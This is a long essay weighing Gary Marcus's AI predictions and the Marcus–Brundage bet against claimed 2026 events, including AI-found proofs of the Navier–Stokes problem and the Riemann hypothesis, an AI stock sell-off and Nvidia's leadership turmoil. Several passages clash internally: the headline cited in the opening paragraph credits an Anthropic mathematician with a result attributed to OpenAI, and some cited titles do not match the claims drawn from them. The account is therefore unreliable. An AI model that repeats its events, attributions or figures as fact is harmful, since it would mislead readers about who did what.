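In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM had resolved, a milestone for AI but probably not the equivalent of a Nobel.

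In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. This result is a much stronger candidate because the problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026), so the human share of the work may have been small. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, AI carried out the proof but people supplied an important part of the idea.

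The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, is the best candidate for an important result. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The human involvement is harder to excuse here. In a statement quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), Alpöge described finding the proof "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That sounds like a collaboration,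 and an expert's choice of direction may contribute far more than the hours spent on it suggest.

Nobody yet knows whether the proof shifts a paradigm, because nobody has digested it. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain new ideas, but a judge would have to wait for someone to find them.

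An earlier result on the Riemann zeta function fits the condition on human involvement much better. Anthropic reported that the person in charge mostly sent Claude encouragement such as "keep going". Claude had other agents look for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the finding was new and had it proved again from scratch. But the result was a much smaller advance than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be. AI has therefore come close to meeting each part of task 9, though probably not all of them in a single result. Whether AI has completed the task is debatable, which few people would have expected when Marcus and Brundage made the bet.

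### Code and games

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark that is relevant to task 6, which concerns bug-free code. In MirrorCode, AI works alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56% in July. This result counts against the claim that AI could do task 6 reliably at that point, especially since a program to copy is a more exact target than a non-expert's description.

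The mathematical results complicate the judgment of task 6, because Lean proofs are code. Armstrong's project on one theorem about fluid flow ran to 414,000 lines, and Lean verified every step. A cheap model wrote much of the code in these projects and got about 80% of it right, and stronger models fixed the rest. This works because Lean shows the agents exactly where a proof fails. Ordinary programs have no equivalent check, and a non-expert's description usually leaves some of their behaviour unspecified. Task 6 is arguable if formal proofs count, but a strict judge would say that they belong to task 10 and should not earn Brundage two points.

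Task 4, picking up almost any new video game within minutes or hours, looks unmet. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they improve. In July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience, though newer models may do better. This is only indirect evidence, since a board game doesn't test reflexes or vision, and a player can grasp the basics of a game without getting better at it over many attempts. But the ability EBR-bench measures is close to what Marcus and Brundage had in mind, and a system that lacks it would struggle to pick up "almost any" game.

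### Films, novels, obituaries and briefs

Nothing like Lean can check these tasks, so the verdicts depend much more on what a judge would accept. The tasks on films and novels sensibly require new works. A model may have read many discussions of *Hamlet*, so its answers about Hamlet's motives show little about whether it could follow an unfamiliar plot.

Whether current models can pass the novel and film tasks is arguable. They can take in a whole novel at once and answer questions about it, including questions about what the author only implies, but it is unclear whether they do this "reliably", as Task 2 requires. Judges could test this by writing questions on a dozen novels in the week they come out and comparing the models' answers with those of ordinary readers. Task 2 seems likelier to pass than the film task, because films add sound, images and timing, and knowing when to laugh is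 unusually hard to fake. A judge could record when a cinema audience laughs and ask the model to mark the same moments.

If each factual claim in an obituary has a 99% chance of being right, an obituary with 50 independent claims has only a 61% chance of containing no errors. At 99.9% per claim, the chance rises to 95%. But the terms forbid only "obvious" hallucinations, and the New York Times, whose obituaries set the standard, prints corrections too, so a fair judge would compare the two error rates. The prose must also be engaging and as good as the newspaper's, which is a matter of taste, so whether AI can do this task is also arguable.

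Legal briefs have caused more public embarrassment. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and other courts have since dealt with many similar filings. These cases show that lawyers file work without checking it, but they are weaker evidence about what is feasible for $1 million, because a system can look up every citation in a legal database and delete those it can't find. An experienced lawyer would still need to read the brief to judge whether the real cases support the argument and whether the brief is persuasive. Task 5 is arguable, but it may be one of the easier tasks for Brundage to win.

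### Books and screenplays

Tasks 7 and 8 look unmet. No AI-written book has won a Pulitzer and no AI-written screenplay has won an Oscar, but this is weak evidence because these prizes go to people. Blind comparisons of whole works would be more informative, since a model can write an excellent page without being able to sustain a plot, a voice and a theme over 300 pages. Task 7 also requires both fiction and non-fiction, and Pulitzer-calibre non-fiction often depends on years of interviews and archival research that an AI could not do from a computer. Task 8 may be met first because a screenplay is shorter.

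### The five 2029 predictions

The evidence on films, novels, code and proofs applies equally to the 2029 predictions that Marcus put to Musk. The original prediction about proofs is harder to disprove in one respect, because it covers arbitrary proofs, without the limits added later on what a paper may rely on. But the formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups suggest that even a huge background literature is no longer a barrier. With three years left until the deadline, this prediction is the most likely of the five to fail.

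The prediction about a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen is the safest. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid robot is "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human", and that they are improving very slowly. A cook need not be humanoid, and Brooks was talking about robots in use, so a laboratory might have something better. Still, a robot that could find the pans and make dinner in a stranger's kitchen would be far ahead of the machines Brooks describes.

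In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said Marcus's predictions were concrete and that making them was admirable, but that they weren't good. Someone replied more harshly that the confidence of the predictions showed poor reasoning. Both criticisms fit the prediction about proofs fairly well. Marcus chose a task that seemed to need human expertise and predicted that AI would not master it within seven years, but AI had nearly or entirely done so in a little over four. The criticisms are a poor fit for the prediction about cooking. It is also hard to test whether Marcus was overconfident in the 2022 list, because he attached no probabilities to its five items and his offer to Musk allowed for two of them to fail.

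### How the judges might count

A strict judge would require a reliable demonstration that meets the exact wording of the task, while a generous one would accept strong evidence that a system could do the task within the budget and would forgive the occasional errors that competent people make.

| Task | Status | Strict judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | Arguable | No | Yes |
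| 2. Novels | Arguable | No | Yes |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | Arguable | No | Yes |
| 4. New video games | Unmet | No | No |
| 5. Legal briefs | Arguable | No | Yes |
| 6. Bug-free code | Arguable | No | Yes |
| 7. Pulitzer-calibre books | Unmet | No | No |
| 8. Oscar-calibre screenplays | Unmet | No | No |
| 9. Nobel-calibre discoveries | Arguable | No | Yes |
| 10. Translating proofs | Met in substance | No, until a system passes 20 out of 20 | Yes |

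The strict judge would again count none of the five 2029 predictions as proven wrong. The generous judge would count four, enough for Musk to have won if a single system could do at least three of the tasks.

A strict judge would count none of the tasks in the Brundage bet as done, which matches Marcus's verdict, and a generous judge would count seven. Marcus would win under either count if the bet ended today. With about 13 months left, Brundage would need credit for all seven disputed tasks and at least one of the other three, which involve a video game, a book and a screenplay. The video game task looks like his best chance, because a computer can score games and developers can train models on as many as they like.

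## The yearly predictions and who has scored them

The Brundage bet runs until the end of 2027, but the years covered by two of Marcus's prediction lists are already over. He gave himself seven out of seven for 2024 and sixteen out of seventeen for the 2025 predictions he marked "high confidence". Other people who scored his 2024 list, or much larger sets of his claims, got less favorable results.

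### Seven predictions for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus summed up his predictions for the year in seven short phrases, listed in the table below. At the end of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

He admitted several misses in the same review, but none was among the seven, so his perfect score depends partly on which predictions he chose to count. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, but it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He gave himself partial credit for his overstated forecast that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. AI-generated misinformation had spread as he warned but had done less harm than he feared.

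In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote a critique of the list at Marcus's request. He wrote the opposite of each prediction, asked which of the two better described 2024, and scored the prediction between 0 and 1.

| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's credit | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a huge advance |
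| Price wars | 1 | True enough, though too vague to judge properly |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, since the leading companies had kept their places |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made enormous profits, and a few companies took most of the money |

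The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that 4 was arguable and that 5 would be seriously stretching things.

Marcus called this "incredibly uncharitable" and said he would gladly answer a serious, balanced study of his predictions going back to 1998. The zero for the second prediction annoyed him most. He said practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't. Prediction markets partly support him. In January 2024 forecasters gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025, and it did not. But his prediction also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, so he had not risked much on the release date. His main claim was that there would be no massive advance, and that year OpenAI released o1, which was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. One reader suggested half credit, which seems about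 right.

Marcus granted that 7–10 models was an underestimate but pointed out that only about two existed when he made the prediction. Another reader thought that Marcus and Habryka had been talking to different people. Habryka's circle had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023, based on estimates of chip production, so Marcus's range looked low to them but high to the people he talked to. His prediction would have been correct if he had written "at least seven".

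Marcus also accused Habryka of inventing his own definition of profits. Marcus has a point, because he was plainly talking about companies that build models, and Nvidia sells them chips. But he wrote in his own review that most of the model builders had so far lost money. By his own account of the year, then, his prediction of modest profits split seven to ten ways failed because it was too optimistic.

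The verdict on adoption is the harshest. Habryka took the opposite of "modest" to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest in US history, which leaves out everything in between. He also counted companies that were trying to use AI. Marcus replied that proofs of concept are not adoption and that many firms weren't getting the return they expected. Surveys showed use at work growing quickly, but at the end of 2024 nobody could tell how much of it would last. Half a point each for adoption and the missing GPT-5 would bring Marcus's total to 4.25.

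### Sixteen out of seventeen in 2025

The 2025 list was better designed, because Marcus sorted its 25 predictions by how confident he was. The 17 in the high-confidence group included:

- no AGI, and no single system that could do more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet;
- modest or no profits from AI models, and very little US regulation to protect consumers;
- continuing unreliability, hallucinations and mistakes in reasoning, each as a separate prediction;
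- AI agents that companies would hype endlessly but that would be far from reliable;
- few or no radiologists replaced, and less than 10% of the workforce;
- driverless cars in only a modest number of cities.

He made six more predictions with medium confidence. No company would have a technical moat, few companies would adopt o3 widely, and most would remain tentative about putting AI into production. Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall, OpenAI's video generator Sora would still have trouble with physics, and neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent. His two low-confidence predictions were a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part, and a year without a model generally regarded as a GPT-5-sized leap.

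In December 2025 Marcus counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. He did not say which one he got wrong. One guess is that it was his forecast that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance on regulation, since by November the European Commission was proposing to delay parts of its own AI law.

Marcus gave no count for the other eight predictions, although he mentioned a few as successes. At least one clearly failed, because valuations rose, with OpenAI's more than tripling to about $500 billion. The cyberattack prediction did better than its low confidence might suggest. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for much of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Without a score for all eight, nobody can check whether his medium-confidence predictions came true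 less often than his high-confidence ones, which is the main reason to state confidence levels.

The broadcaster Andrew Keen, introducing an interview with Marcus on Keen On America, called his warnings "eerily accurate" and suggested that Marcus could have scripted 2025 the year before. He cited the limits of LLMs, OpenAI's "bubbly economics" and the hype about AGI. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* listed Marcus along with Mark Zuckerberg and Transformer's own staff.

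### What a hit rate leaves out

Sixteen out of seventeen is 94%. Whether that is good depends first on how sure Marcus was. A well-calibrated forecaster's predictions come true about as often as their stated confidence implies, so one who is 90% sure of each of 17 predictions should get about 15 right. If "high confidence" meant 90%, 16 is good calibration.

The Brier score measures calibration and decisiveness together. It is the average of (p − o)² over all predictions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. At 90% confidence, each of Marcus's 16 hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and his one miss adds 0.9² = 0.81, so his score is (16 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 17, or about 0.057.

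That score is excellent, but we can't learn much from it. Marcus never said what probability he meant, and if he had meant 99%, the score would be 0.058, almost the same. Seventeen predictions are also too few to measure his accuracy precisely. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time in the long run would have about a 12% chance of getting at least 16 of 17 right. That calculation assumes the predictions are independent, but several of Marcus's are nearly the same prediction. If developers had solved hallucinations in 2025, he would probably have been wrong about hallucinations, reliability and agents.

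The difficulty of the questions matters even more. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* describes a forecaster who came 218th out of 4,557 people, in the top 5%, in a contest on the events of 2025 with a Brier score of 0.21. The same forecaster scored 0.12 in another 2025 contest. These scores don't show that Marcus is several times better at forecasting, because the contests asked about things that could easily have gone either way, whereas nine of his seventeen predictions were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, weak regulation or OpenAI's habit of announcing products long before people could use them. Someone who knew little about AI and predicted that 2025 would be like 2024 might have scored as well as he did.

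Some of the predictions could hardly have failed. "Hallucinations will continue to haunt generative AI" would be true even if models made things up a tenth as often as before. It has the same weakness as the lists of questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. The prediction about the workforce is better because the figure could have exceeded 10%, even if few people expected it to.

Marcus also deserves credit for being right where the boldest optimists were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* rated Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any single human "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have AGI by the end of 2025, and Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Neither happened in 2025, though AI did solve such a problem nine months into 2026.

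Less extreme optimists did better. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done fairly well. Todd had been among the optimists, but he found that he too had expected slower progress.

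Other forecasters have made predictions that can be graded more usefully. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in their own scenario of very fast AI progress with what had happened. They found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. A reader who slowed their scenario down by a third would have known roughly what to expect, even though they got many of the numbers wrong and might look worse than Marcus on a simple count of hits and misses. Nobody can make a similar adjustment to a prediction like "reasoning flubs will continue".

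### Goldblatt's count of 2,218 claims

A yearly list holds only the predictions Marcus chose to include. In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt tried to avoid this selection in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* by extracting every testable claim from 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. He found 2,218 claims and had Claude and ChatGPT score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked.

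Marcus was most accurate about specific technical faults and least accurate when he predicted a collapse. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt said that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. Goldblatt called the overall accuracy "a distraction". He thought it mattered more that the evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims about deep learning hitting a wall, and that Marcus made more of these claims as the contradictions increased.

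Claude gave a verdict on each of the 2,218 claims from its own judgment, without recording its reasons or sources. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared those with AI companies' documentation, as a more conservative check. Goldblatt then combined the results, but no person verified the verdicts.

One critic asked what basis Claude had for marking as supported the claim that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misleads customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt answered that real evidence existed, including federal investigations, but conceded that the dataset contained none of it and that for now the verdict was "just 'Claude said so.'" He also admitted he had no clean answer to the problem of language models judging claims about language models. He invited people to check any verdict that looked wrong, and one critic replied that he should have done that work himself.

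Goldblatt's main defence was that the distribution of verdicts is informative even if any single verdict is arguable, and that the two models' verdicts matched on the clearest groups of claims. Random errors would largely cancel out over 2,218 claims, but a bias shared by both models would not, for instance if both treated whatever the press repeats most often as true. Two people could easily check whether the models' verdicts were too generous or too harsh by scoring a random hundred of the claims without seeing those verdicts.

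Even with more accurate verdicts, the score would still weight every claim equally. One critic found that the supported claims included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", a remark about an AI-generated picture, which counts as much as a forecast that the industry will collapse. A writer who made ninety obvious criticisms and ten false predictions of disaster would score 90%. Another commenter suggested tracing how the claims support each other, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one. That would be much harder to automate, but it would come closer to measuring what people disagree about, since even enthusiasts accept that LLMs hallucinate.

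### The 2026 list and the market

Goldblatt scored the bubble claims before the autumn of 2026, when market events provided the best evidence so far for Marcus's view. Marcus began warning in August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. Fortune (2025) described his warnings during an early scare in August 2025, when a sell-off temporarily took $1 trillion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

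That December Marcus predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble" and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He cited the excitement in September 2025 over Oracle's deal to supply OpenAI with computing power. He added that valuations might rise before they fell.

They rose for another ten months. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October 2026, with its companies worth roughly $70 trillion, and then lost about $8 trillion in six weeks. Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported heavy losses on 5 November in companies tied to data-centre construction. A week later Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, the S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion in a day,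 but ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were down 7% two days later.

In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) concluded on 16 November that the bubble had finally popped, and noted that Oracle had fallen about 61% since he declared its deal the peak. His call on Oracle was very good, but "peak in 2025" was wrong by most of a year for the market as a whole. He more or less conceded this in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), where he wrote that "hypey valuations" had lasted a lot longer than he expected.

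His explanation has held up better than his timing. He had argued since 2023 that companies using similar methods on similar data would have no lasting advantage over one another, would cut prices and would struggle to make a profit. Investors' doubts about whether AI spending will pay off started the autumn sell-off, but Huang's departure made it worse, and Marcus (2026) said he had not expected any of that affair. He also thought Anthropic would be lucky to go public at a value of $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press reported that it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, and Fortune reported in December that the shares were about 45% above the offer price.

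An 11% fall that the market has partly reversed is not yet a collapse. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, agrees that AI is "already a bubble" but expects the downturn to begin before the 2028 election (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). His forecast can be checked by that date. In August, Marcus (2026, *Two ways it might all fall apart*) expected everything to collapse "sooner or later", a forecast with no deadline, so a year of rising prices could not disprove it.

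His other forecasts for 2026 did better:

- **No AGI in 2026 or 2027.** This looks right so far by his own definition, because even the best systems are less reliable than people at many ordinary tasks.
- **Home robots that are "all demo and very little product".** This also looks right, given how little Rodney Brooks thinks deployed humanoid robots can do.
- **More work on world models and neurosymbolic AI.** This is probably true, but he gave no measure, and on his broad use of "neurosymbolic" almost any new AI agent would count.
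- **A growing backlash, with AI an issue in the midterm elections for the first time.** This probably came true as well. It was a safe prediction, since technology investors had already launched a political group with over $100 million for the midterms in August 2025.

He added that Donald Trump might eventually distance himself from AI because of the backlash. In November, Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, which is close to the opposite, though "may eventually" sets no deadline.

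Apart from ruling out AGI, Marcus predicted little about what AI software would be able to do in 2026. The year's mathematical discoveries did not lower his hit rate, because it covers only the predictions he chose to make. Yet they were among the year's most important developments, and few people who relied on his list would have expected them.

His last prediction was that he would do less well than in 2025. If the forecast of a peak counts as a miss and the other four main forecasts as hits, he scored 80%, down from 94%, so this prediction was also correct. He had thought his score would fall for "a happy reason", which was that researchers had become more open to new ideas and might make real progress. Instead, it fell because investors kept their faith in LLMs longer than he expected.
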